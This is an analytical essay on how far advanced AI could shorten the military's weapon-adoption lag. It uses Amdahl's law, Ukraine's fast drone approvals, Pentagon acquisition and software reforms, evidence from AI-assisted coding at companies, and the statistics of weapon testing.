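Redesigning a step can lower the limit on how far AI shortens the programme. If AI altered the missile so that an existing factory could build it, production set-up might fall from 20 months to five. With design and requirements also ten times faster, the programme would take 51 months. Amdahl's formula still applies, but p rises from a half to two-thirds and the limit falls from 60 months to 40. The history of electrification suggests that such redesigns matter a great deal. Ding and Dafoe recount that factories saved little energy when they only swapped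 a steam engine for an electric motor. The main gains came after factories rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor, which took further inventions and time.

Dropping a step cuts its time to zero, which is the same as speeding it up without limit, so it too only changes p. Dropping a step also doesn't require AI. Ukraine cut its approval time for drones to as little as two weeks by accepting more failures, and the Pentagon has abolished the slow formal process by which it used to set requirements. Steckler worries that companies also learned from this process what to build, and that they will be less sure without it. If he is right, some of the time saved at the start will be lost later to rework. AI might make it safer to drop a step by giving officials another way to learn what they used to learn from it, but this would have to be shown for each step.

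The most ambitious reply is that robots could raise p for physical work. Lavelle considers general-purpose robots still too clumsy for many of the tasks involved in building high-grade military hardware. That could change, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the conditions under which physical work would remain a bottleneck. If computing power is finite, people may keep doing physical tasks because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, they keep doing them only if at least one essential task is impossible to automate at any finite cost. The second condition is hard to meet, so a permanent physical barrier seems unlikely, but a temporary one is much more plausible. The robots must first be built from motors, batteries and chips that are already in short supply, and they would not shorten a test that requires a winter at sea.

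Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people usually give a bigger machine a bigger job, rather than using it to do the same job faster. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three simulations on 1,024 processors, and between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential. By Amdahl's formula, the speed-up should have been between about 110 and 200. The team measured more than 1,000 for each simulation, because it had scaled up the problems along with the machine. A military with abundant AI might likewise run thirty programmes where it now runs ten. It would have more weapons to choose from, and perhaps better ones, but each would still take as long to reach its units. Gustafson's reply is therefore a good reason to expect more military innovation, but gives little reason to expect a shorter lag.

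Most of these replies therefore depend mainly on how quickly p would rise. Economists who study automation face the same question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, separates how much AI gets done on the tasks it can perform from the share of tasks it can perform at all, much as Amdahl's formula separates s from p. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at those already automated, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate is rough because they used an AI research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. It also measures output, whereas the adoption lag is a length of time. But it fits the example, in which faster design soon stopped helping.

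Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that the scarcest one limits total output, and in their model growth explodes only once AI has automated the last of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly expects large gains only once AI can do the vast majority of tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

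For a weapon programme, the equivalent question is whether AI speeds up testing, production and training as well as design and paperwork. If it could speed up 80% of the 120 months instead of half, the minimum time would fall from 60 months to 24.

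## The case that urgency and policy set the lag more than capability does

Officials can shorten a weapon programme without AI by skipping an approval, accepting a less reliable weapon or finding money before the next budget. The third view holds that much of the lag is delay that officials have chosen or at least tolerated. If so, a frightened or determined government could remove most of that delay with the technology it already has. A government that felt safe would gain little from better AI, because its officials would feel no pressure to use the time saved.

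A good test would be a country where the danger grew while AI stayed the same. Ukraine in 2022 comes close.

### Ukraine's approvals

Before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, according to Steckler. In December 2022 Oleksii Reznikov, then the defence minister, announced that Ukraine had approved seven drones in 30 days under a simpler procedure, as reported in Egypt Independent's *Ukraine's army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. ChatGPT had been released less than two weeks earlier, so language models can't have contributed much. The fastest approvals have since fallen to about two weeks. Going from one year to two weeks is a 26-fold speed-up, well above the tenfold speed-up assumed for AI-assisted design in the 120-month example.

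Ukraine saved much of this time by giving decisions to people who could make them sooner. Commanders can buy drones and short-range jammers without asking the General Staff, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*. A further reform followed on 2 March 2026, according to sk.ua's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. Experts can now evaluate a product without the state first confirming that it needs it. Makers now approve their own specifications, and a drone maker's own quality certificate is enough for a sale, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* explains.

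The drawback is that more bad drones reach the front. One soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using any that go wrong. That policy is sensible for a drone that costs less than $1,000 but would be terrible for a fighter jet.

Urgency did less to speed Ukraine's adoption of fighter jets. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and it took several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently. The F-16 was decades old, so no new technology was needed. Even during the war, Ukrainian leaders at first resisted cheap, small piloted drones, and later those guided by fibre-optic cable, because they seemed too low-tech. They accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground.

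### LUCAS and Replicator

The US military can also move fast when it wants to. The Pentagon showed the LUCAS attack drone to the public in July 2025 and used it in combat seven months later, according to the Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard Innovation Accelerates Timeline for Combat Attack System* (2026). A newsletter article, *LUCAS*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, set up a squadron for the drone in December, four months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster work on such weapons. It also reports that a Navy ship launched one on 16 December and that LUCAS was in combat by 28 February 2026.

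The squadron existed before it had a war to fight, and orders from senior leaders had much of the effect that danger had in Ukraine. The Pentagon also needed no new law to buy the LUCAS drone, which it did with a $30 million contract through a programme dating from 2022. But LUCAS had unusual advantages, since its design was already proven and one command wanted it immediately.

Replicator also had a senior backer in Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who launched it, but it delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy in interviews with Steckler. Hicks did not ask for a separate budget because she hoped to avoid new bureaucracy, so the money came from the armed services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services picked the drones, and most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost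 about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. The Pentagon split responsibility for buying them between two offices, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

These obstacles were human decisions, which fits the third view. But Hicks could not overrule all of them, so a leader's determination achieves little without control of the money and the contracts. Weak American manufacturing also held Replicator back, and no decision in 2023 could have fixed that within two years. Replicator's defenders point out that it put thousands more drones on contract, as MeriTalk reported. Others told The Washington Times (2025) that its real achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys things, which may be true but was not the target Hicks had set.

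### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has since tried to remove many of these delays by order. Its record so far is a fair test of how much policy can do without a major war at home.

Two of the changes affect all weapons. The Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the formal process that requirements had to pass through. It also replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each of whom controls a group of related weapons. Under that arrangement, one person could have been in charge of both halves of the Switchblade. But the new executives also take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that separate teams used to do, and the Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025. Central control does not guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme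 since 2001, with more than a decade of delays.

Most large programmes now under way began before these changes, so their delivery dates can't yet show whether the changes work. Steckler cites a US Army study that concluded that repeated attempts at acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009 had led to only minor improvements.

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy goes further by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, including rules on testing, contracting and permission to connect software to military networks. In the strategy, Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", in effect ordering wartime urgency in peacetime. But the board cannot pass a budget or supply the people who do the necessary checks, and the Pentagon had already made deep cuts to its testing office.

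Hegseth set two deadlines against which the results can be checked. One required seven flagship AI projects to give a first demonstration within six months, by July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials promised that ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that they arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, mentions months of security testing. Approving a company's first model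 probably takes longer than updating it, so later versions may come closer to the 30-day target. Still, neither the quality of the models nor the defense secretary's order got them to staff in under eight months, even though the software needed no factory and its makers had millions of civilian users.

The Pentagon seems to have moved faster when it had a pressing reason. After its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude, it cleared seven more AI companies for its most secret networks on 1 May. Kane and Chaudhry complain that its capacity to evaluate models did not grow to match. They also argue more generally that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the staff, policies and infrastructure that broad adoption requires. A government finding supports them: the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according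 to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

President Trump extended the policy to all national security agencies in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told them to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. The agencies had 120 days, until early October, to update their buying procedures so they could quickly take on new models from several companies. He also ordered a plan for secure computing centres and a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure the AI is reliable. Their objection is slightly unfair, because Trump did order defence and intelligence chiefs to write a joint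 strategy for reliability, though he set aside no money for the work.

The most specific orders concern defence against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, published on 2 October, in which Hegseth told reviewers to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. He also ordered a single process for approving software on military networks, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests. He could only ask for recommendations on radio frequencies, due within 30 days, because other government departments share control of the spectrum.

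A corrected version followed on 5 November. Officials must now record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). This is a clever idea because an official who approves a jammer that disrupts a nearby airport will probably be blamed, while one who delays the request for six months usually will not. With delays on record, officials could be blamed for those too. It is too early to tell whether approvals have become faster, and officials might respond by approving requests they have not properly read.

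### What has reached the troops

Deliveries are a better measure than orders. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), which summarises a Pentagon release, reports that by early November 2026 the Pentagon had sent Central Command more than 25,000 of these systems that year, for about $782 million. That total overstates the improvement on Replicator, because more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, a category that can include handheld jammers. About 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were crewless boats and submarines. One command therefore received over 1,400 of the kind of weapon Replicator was mainly about in ten months. This is real progress, though still short of "multiple thousands", and it happened during a war with Iran, so policy alone doesn't explain it.

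After the second round of its Drone Dominance competition, the Pentagon plans a larger purchase of about 60,000 small drones from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The same leadership is allowing much more time for bigger aircraft. The Air Force hopes to have 500 of its first drone wingmen, jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). So far, urgency and reform have mostly sped up the adoption of cheap equipment that factories could already make.

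### What total war would leave in place

Steckler concludes that a total war with an equal adversary would lower most barriers to adopting AI. He expects political obstacles to fall first, since Congress would be unlikely to argue over individual budget lines in the opening weeks. Bureaucratic obstacles would fall next, as they did after Pearl Harbor, when the US government created a War Production Board with sweeping power over industry within weeks. Military culture would change more slowly, as it did in Ukraine. Commanders would accept less testing, but they would still refuse equipment that put their own troops in too much danger.

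The remaining barriers are mostly physical. War would not quickly end the dependence on Chinese drone parts, and units would still need time to reorganise around new weapons and practise with them. The American mobilisation of the 1940s is a slightly misleading precedent, because the United States had two years to prepare before it joined the war. Steckler worries that a future war might end before militaries had finished adjusting.

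A smaller war may not create enough urgency. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. The soldiers were in extreme danger, but the US government did not feel threatened as Ukraine's did in 2022.

If war cut requirements and funding from 24 months to two, and testing from 20 months to five, the 120-month programme would take 83 months, slightly less than the 87.6 it takes when AI makes design ten times faster. With both changes it would take about 51. AI saves about 32 months in either case, which is 27% of the peacetime programme and 39% of the wartime one. The numbers are invented, but whenever urgency and AI shorten different steps in a sequence, each increases the share of the remaining time that the other saves. If both mainly shortened the same steps, such as paperwork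 that a government would waive in wartime anyway, AI would save much less additional time.

### Whether AI would create the urgency

Urgency and capability may not be separate causes, because advanced AI might itself frighten governments into adopting it faster. The US government already uses it to argue for speed. In the January strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and he judges that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In his June memorandum, Trump justifies faster adoption partly by what rivals are doing with military AI.

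The missed July deadline suggests that talking about a race does not produce the fear that Ukraine felt. Steckler thinks an adversary visibly using AI to threaten Americans would almost certainly end serious domestic resistance to military AI. Visibility matters because a rival's progress in a secret laboratory is much easier to doubt or ignore than a lost battle or a crippling cyberattack. Even a frightened government might put its money into research and data centres and leave its test ranges and training schools as they were.

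Fear could also weaken the link between how good the AI is and how fast militaries adopt it. A country that feels behind has more reason to hurry, so the country with the weaker models might have the shortest lag. Other fears slow adoption. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from national security systems after declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were already using the model in war.

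If AI shortens the lag mainly by alarming governments, the lag would shrink unevenly as models improved. It might stay near its peacetime length through several generations of better AI, then fall quickly after a shock, at least for the steps officials control.

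## Does faster code writing put military software into use sooner?

Software is the easiest place to test these three views, because AI already writes much of it and producing it doesn't require a factory. If faster coding doesn't bring military software into use much sooner, faster design is unlikely to do so for missiles.

### From a request to an installed update

Suppose fighter pilots complain that their cockpit display keeps labelling a civilian radar as an enemy one. Someone in the programme office has to turn the complaint into a precise change and rank it above the other changes waiting. A developer writes the code, then colleagues review and test it. An official decides whether to grant an "authority to operate", the Pentagon's term for accepting the security risk of running the new version on a military system.

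Engineers also have to run the code on the aircraft's own computers, first in a laboratory and then in flight, because a program that works on a developer's machine may fail when connected to a real radar. The last step is installation. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so staff have to check the files and move them onto the network. A submarine may be out of contact for weeks, and a jet has to be on the ground with a technician free to load the update.

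AI speeds up writing code more than any other step. It can also draft tests, look for flaws during review and assemble the evidence that the authorising official needs. It does much less to free up an aircraft, and it can't make the official accept a risk. Amdahl's law applies to a small update as much as to a whole weapon. If writing the code takes four weeks of a six-month path, doing it instantly still leaves about five months.

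The Pentagon has been slow to get even the benefit of faster coding. In February 2026 it asked companies for AI coding tools because its developers had no department-wide access to tools that were common in business, MeriTalk reported. Officials said the lack of access was slowing the delivery of important software.

### The September 2026 instruction

On 31 August 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, signed *Accelerated Mission Software*, an instruction on how the department should build and manage software. It came into force on 8 September and covers nearly all military software beyond the research and prototype stage. It encourages developers to use AI to automate their work and deliver capabilities sooner.

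The Pentagon's safeguards require developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. All AI-generated code must undergo the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, including checks for logical errors and subtle bugs. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, noted that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly, which gives them a good reason to review the code carefully.

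These rules seem sensible, but they still require people to read the most critical code, such as flight controls and weapon release. If AI produced changes faster than people could check them, a backlog would form, as in chip design. DoD guidance already warns its programmers that generative AI turns them from creators into reviewers. For less critical changes, the instruction requires review but doesn't explicitly require a human reviewer, so AI may be able to do more of that review.

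Another rule bars developers from putting non-public code or documents into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and has approval. A better model therefore cannot help a classified programme until officials approve it for the programme's network.

The instruction's rules on authorisation could save more time than its encouragement of AI. Software teams must produce security evidence in a standard machine-readable form, and officials must accept that evidence from one another instead of repeating the assessment. Tests and security scans are supposed to run with every code change rather than as a final check. Independent government testers must still attack the software periodically, however much of the other checking is automated.

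Officials could have ordered most of this without advanced AI. Katie Arrington, who was acting chief information officer before Davies, had already begun a 90-day effort to find a faster way to assess and buy software, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Initiates 90-Day Sprint For New Plan To 'Fast Track' Software Acquisition*. It is too early to see results from the new instruction.

### What happened at software companies

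Companies have used AI to write code for longer than the Pentagon has, and most of them don't need a military official's permission to release it. Their experience gives a rough upper limit on how much sooner the Pentagon might put software into use if only coding became faster.

The best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched developers to estimate what changed with each generation of AI tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total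 use of apps didn't grow.

The gain disappeared at the point of use, which is where the adoption lag ends. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. This is consistent with the view that the slowest steps determine how long the whole process takes.

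However, the study counts releases and doesn't measure how long each one took. If developers had the same amount of work in progress as before, 30% more releases would mean that each took about 23% less time. If they used AI to start more projects at once, each release might have taken as long as before. A military programme with one urgent update could do better than these averages by putting all the extra effort into that update.

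Companies' reports about their own work are more mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but the quantity of code is a weak measure of how soon anyone benefits from it. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that reviewing the code has become the next constraint at many firms.

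The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and developers at Google together finished one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. AI can find many of its own mistakes in a migration because it can check the new program against the old one. Armed forces have plenty of old software to move, so migration is one of the more promising uses.

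According to The Decoder, AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review it. These figures don't measure how much sooner the finished software reaches users.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does see an effect on its products. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November.

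He did not claim that AI did this without people, and a laboratory can release more models without improving them faster. AI progress also depends on how many experiments the laboratory's computers can run, so his remark is only loosely relevant to how soon a military update reaches its users.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Security work also suggests that speeding up one step may not speed up the steps after it. Anthropic has used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Its dashboard shows 5,087 findings reported to the projects' maintainers, but VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws five months into the project.

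The two counts may not be from the same day, but together they imply that about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed. On 22 May the share was about 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security specialists. The share fell because reports roughly tripled after that date while fixes only doubled.

Human review slows the process even before maintainers see a report. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws on the dashboard, and Anthropic describes this review as the rate-limiting step. The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false.

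VulnCheck doubts that the findings are as good as this rate implies. It points out that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and that five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, yielded only one real vulnerability. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mostly because many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). False reports take up time maintainers need for real ones.

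The low number of fixes also reflects who maintains the code. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and VulnCheck hears that they are overwhelmed. Large companies with paid teams have done better. Oracle now finds and fixes flaws several times faster than before, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. The Pentagon can also pay people to fix flaws, but it depends on a lot of code that contractors and volunteers control, and a published fix doesn't protect a warship until someone installs it.

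### What a proof covers

A better way to deal with the review bottleneck might be to give reviewers less to read. Formal verification does this with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Engineers have verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems this way, but even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write, according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an article by Galois, a company that specialises in such methods.

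A test checks what a program does on particular inputs, while a proof establishes that a stated property holds for every input the statement covers. For example, a proof might show that a program that reads radar messages can never write outside its own memory, for any message up to a set length. A small, trusted program checks each logical step of the proof, so reviewers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it or follow all of it, but they do have to check that the property is the right one.

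AI can already do part of the work of proving software correct. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many complex proof steps independently when Galois tried it, but it needed an expert to act as its project manager. More capable models should need less expert help, and if they can produce proofs cheaply, they could remove much of the checking required before military software is put into use.

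But a proof covers only what is in its statement. The proof in the radar example wouldn't cover longer messages, and memory safety doesn't show that a program gives useful answers. A targeting program with no memory errors could still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the software and hardware underneath. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a data-compression program verified in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. A barrage of unusual inputs exposed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran, which contained the error.

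Proofs look most useful to the Pentagon as evidence for an authority to operate. An official could accept a machine-checked property without ordering another review of it. Proofs can't replace live trials, which also test the radar, the pilot and the enemy's likely response.

### How much of the F-35's delay was coding?

The F-35 fighter's Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade shows how these steps interact in a real weapon. It adds better processors, more memory and new cockpit displays, which many later improvements need. TR-3 was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). By the end of September 2025, 158 jets had arrived with the new equipment, but US forces had received none that were ready for combat, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

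The software was so unstable that the programme switched off some combat functions on the new jets, though they already worked on older ones, so that forces could at least use the new jets for training. It should have been relatively easy to write, because its main task was to make existing functions work on new hardware.

Coding was only one cause of the delay. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) also attributes the delay to an immature processor design, which led to late deliveries and poor quality, and to a new sensor system that would not be complete until 2026. Test pilots found that TR-3 sometimes failed to start because of a combination of software and hardware flaws. In February 2025 the last stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, over 1,600 of them for TR-3 hardware.

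GAO doesn't say how many months each cause added, and the causes overlapped, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from coding. But the programme didn't consider the processor fully mature until July 2025, more than two years after the original deadline. Even with perfect software, the whole upgrade would still have been late, though some jets might have been useful earlier.

Software for the older TR-2 hardware, which nearly the whole fleet already had, gives a cleaner view. DOT&E compares three versions:

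| Software version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | From first test flight to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 months |

The programme had planned to release 30R08 in March 2023, 15 months after its first test flight. In the year to September 2025, testers reported 17 faults in its functions, many of which had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign that the programme had not tested well enough whether each change broke something else. A shortage of suitable aircraft also hampered testing, since most of those used for development had already moved to TR-3.

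Thirteen builds in 45 months is about three and a half months per build. Suppose, for illustration, that writing the code took one month of each build. Instant coding would then have cut the total from 45 months to about 32. Getting the software right in six builds, with coding no faster, would have cut it to about 21, and doing both would have cut it to about 15.

AI could therefore have helped the F-35 more by writing better tests and catching faults before a flight than by writing code faster. If it had written code faster but with more hidden faults, the extra builds needed to fix them could have used up all the time it saved.

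### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which each military software change reached each step, from the original request to regular use by units. The new instruction may help produce this evidence, because DoW now requires its organisations to measure the whole flow, from funding and contracting to operational use, instead of judging each step separately.

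A good study would give AI tools to some teams several months before others, preferably at random, and compare software changes of similar size and risk. It would include changes that failed or were never finished, because leaving them out would make work with AI look faster than it was. It would also record faults found after installation, because a quick update doesn't get software into use sooner if crews switch it off.

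If the median time from request to use fell by about as many weeks as the time spent writing code, faster coding would be a real but limited gain. If finished changes piled up waiting for review, authorisation or an aircraft, AI would mostly have moved the delay from coding to those later steps. If the median fell by much more than the coding time saved, AI would also be speeding up the later steps or reducing how often software had to repeat them. Researchers could separate AI's effect from that of the new rules by comparing teams that had the same rules but different AI tools. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether more capable models continued to shorten the wait.

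## How far can testing be shortened?

Weapons would still need testing even if AI sped up their coding and design. Testing takes 20 of the 120 months in the invented programme. AI could cut that time by doing the desk work of testing faster, or by producing weapons with fewer faults to find and fix. It is much harder to see how AI could replace the trials themselves.

### What the law requires

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a missile meets its specification, first on a bench, then with the real guidance computer connected to a simulated flight, then in the air. They expect failures and use them to correct the design. Operational testing involves typical users, so a missile that hit every target its engineers set up could still fail because crews took too long to load it in the rain.

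*Title 10* of the U.S. Code bars the largest US weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards, the director must report to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. *Major systems and munitions programs*, another section of the Code, sets a similar condition for realistic tests of whether a system can survive attack.

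An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not satisfy the production rule. Even a perfect simulator therefore could not replace the final live trials of a major weapon unless Congress changed the law, which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. The law also bars a contractor that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it. If one company's AI model had helped design a missile, the Pentagon might need another company's model to help plan the test.

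However, the law restricts production more than use. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, the director has to report on it as soon as practicable, but the Pentagon doesn't have to delay using it. Under the U.S. Code, low-rate production also continues in the meantime, partly to supply copies for the tests. A military in a hurry could fight with those early copies, but it could not move to full production until testing was over.

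### Where the time goes

RAND, which does much of its research for the US armed forces, estimated in 2004 that testing accounted for about 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Testing's share of development time could be quite different. If it were the same, and testing did not overlap with other work, instant testing would shorten an aircraft's development by about a fifth and the whole adoption lag by a smaller fraction.

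RAND also found that testing's share of costs had shown no clear trend for 20 to 30 years, even though testers had better instruments and used more simulation. Test staff said that individual tests had become cheaper. RAND thought this was probably offset by weapons becoming more complex and test programmes growing to match. The same could happen with AI, which would make each test cheaper but also give weapons more functions to test.

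The MQ-8C Fire Scout, a crewless Navy helicopter, shows that a first flight is a poor guide to when a weapon will be ready. According to Steckler, the military made an urgent request in 2011, Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. It was not cleared for operations until 2019, after six more years of development and of operational and safety assessments. Testing doesn't account for all six years, since development continued throughout. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft.

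THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, took even longer. The contract dates from 1992, testing began in 1995, and the first system did not reach the field until 2008. The tests failed for years, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. If that is right, the delay seen in testing was caused by earlier problems in design and manufacturing.

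As with the F-35's software, AI could have helped most by catching faults before a flight. This may be the main way AI shortens testing, because a weapon that passes first time doesn't need months of repairs and repeat trials. But if AI let a programme rush its design, testing could take longer.

### How many trials it takes

Even a faultless weapon needs a certain number of trials, because testers don't know in advance that it is faultless. Suppose a drone fails dangerously with probability p on each flight, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of n flights without a failure is then:

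(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean flights, testers can rule out any failure rate p that would have made that record very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting the chance of n clean flights, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

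The table shows what it implies for a range that can fly 20 trials a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | One range | Ten ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1.5 weeks | about a day |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 weeks | 150 weeks |

This calculation does not depend on how capable the AI is. Cutting testing from 150 weeks to 15 takes more ranges, aircraft and crews, which a government could pay for today. The table also helps to explain how Ukraine can approve some drones in two weeks, because a unit that can accept one drone in ten failing needs only about 30 successful flights.

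These figures assume that the drone never fails during testing. If it fails once, testers need about 4,700 flights to reach the same conclusion as they would from 3,000 flights without a failure. Even a drone that fails once in 2,000 flights, which is twice as good as a 1-in-1,000 standard requires, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 flights has a 74% chance. Better AI would therefore save some time by making the drone more reliable than the standard requires, but it could not reduce the number of flights below 3,000.

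A substantial change to the AI model may restart the count of tests. Fixing one problem in a model often creates others, which researchers call a seesaw effect. Steckler describes a case in which developers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, and the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more. If developers replaced a drone's model every four weeks, ten ranges could fly each version only 800 times, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 270.

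The military could freeze one version until its tests were finished, but it would then field a model several versions out of date. It could also repeat only the tests whose results a change might affect. That works well for a new wing or battery, but it is hard to know which behaviours a neural network has kept after retraining, and therefore which tests to repeat.

### What AI can take over

AI could reduce the number of trials needed by choosing them better. Suppose all of a drone's failures occur in a tenth of the conditions it will meet, such as low sun or heavy jamming. If it fails once in 1,000 flights overall, it fails once in 100 under those conditions, so 300 flights there without a failure would give as much assurance as 3,000 spread evenly. AI that had run millions of simulated flights might be good at finding those conditions. If it picked the wrong ones, the 300 flights would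 be very weak evidence that the drone was reliable.

Analysis would be easier to shorten. Testers could have AI go through the recordings from every sensor overnight, find the cause of a failure and propose the next day's flights. They could also learn more from each missile shot by measuring how far it missed instead of only whether it hit. AI could draft the test plan and the final report too, though the director would still have to approve the plan and give an opinion on the results.

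Virtually all the test programmes in RAND's study used simulation. It reduced the risk of live tests and often shortened them, but in many programmes parts of the models were not mature enough for officials to skip the live tests. Simulators have improved since 2004, and advanced AI should improve them further. But testers can only confirm that a simulator is right about a new weapon by comparing its results with live trials of that weapon, so the first trials are the hardest to replace.

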